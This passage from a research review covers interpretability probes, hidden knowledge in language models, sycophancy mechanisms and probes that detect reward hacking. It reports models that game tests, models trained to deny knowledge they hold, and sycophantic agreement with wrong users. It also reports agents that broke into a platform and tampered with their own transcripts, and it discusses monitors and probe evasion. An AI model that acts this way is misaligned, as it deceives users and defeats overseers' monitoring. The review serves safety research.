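A badly placed threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. It can't easily explain those of Halawi and colleagues either, since they adjusted each label's probability for the model's general preference before measuring accuracy. The objection applies more to studies that compare a probe with a model's written answers. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which covers 18 open models, reports that the gap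 between probe and output shrank only from 0.70 to 0.63 as Llama models grew from about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The output probabilities may contain some of the information that the probe finds but the written answers lack.

The two studies may also disagree because their tasks differ. The logic prompts contain everything the model needs, while Gekhman and colleagues' questions require facts from memory, the one area where Ashuach and colleagues found a private signal. Training may also explain the disagreement, because the probe in *Inside-Out* learned from labelled answers to about 2,000 questions on the same four relations, while the output scores had no training. Training a small classifier on several output probabilities, with the same labels, would make the comparison fairer.

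Evidence from outputs alone supports the idea that models store facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models encode nearly all the facts tested but often fail to recall them. Letting the models reason before answering recovered many of these facts. Internal access isn't always the best way to uncover such knowledge. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue.

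### Does a user's wrong opinion override the right answer?

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that they register the error first. In 12 open models, a median of 67% of the attention heads that responded most to a user's false belief were also among those that responded most to false statements in general. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed at about 70%. The error signal had therefore been reducing sycophantic agreement.

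A model that gives a wrong answer has not necessarily retrieved the right one first. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed no preference among the options until after layer 16, when the wrong one rose directly. They then replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from a prompt without the user's opinion. This began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, so the opinion had reached that token before the model retrieved any answer. The opinion therefore biased the retrieval rather than overriding a finished answer.

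When the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, different heads suppressed that answer and promoted another, which is much closer to an override. Pandey's findings are compatible with both cases, since a model can represent a user's claim as false without having retrieved the correct answer. Pandey also found a mid-network excess in logit-lens readings, like the one in *Overthinking the Truth*, that was 127% in Gemma 2 2B but zero in Llama 3.1 70B. Stopping at an earlier layer may therefore help larger models less.

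### Probes that look for reward hacking

Developers already want to use such readouts for monitoring. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, which describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. Goodfire examined three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The behaviour included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions instead of solving the problem.

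The probes use a direction that Goodfire found by subtracting class averages over simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well from these examples to long agent runs. They also caught cases that another language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning. This matters because agents can alter what they write. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

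With hacking this common, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 50% to 96% of the time, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the number of hacks caught. To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire searched for the internet text that activated it most. One passage described computers built to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages make it less likely that the direction tracks a coincidental feature of the training code. They also suggest that false alarms might occur when a model only reads about cheating, or considers it and decides against it.

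The title's claim that models "know" goes further than this evidence. The signal shows that a model represents something like gaming a test while it is gaming one, but not that the model had an honest solution and overrode it. An impossible task would have no honest solution to override.

Other work tests whether the direction influences behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also builds probes from differences of averages, and changes the hidden state only when its component along the direction passes a threshold. This intervention reduced reward hacking, even in ordinary-language tasks, although the directions came from coding. The result is evidence that a similar signal helps cause the behaviour, but steering can work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

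A monitor may also be used on models that hack less consistently than the examples it was trained on. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor only on a benign version and a fully hacking version of each model, then tests it on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. This is a fairer test of partial misbehaviour than trying new prompts on the same two versions. A model that has learned to evade a probe would be even harder to monitor, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* leaves that test to future work.
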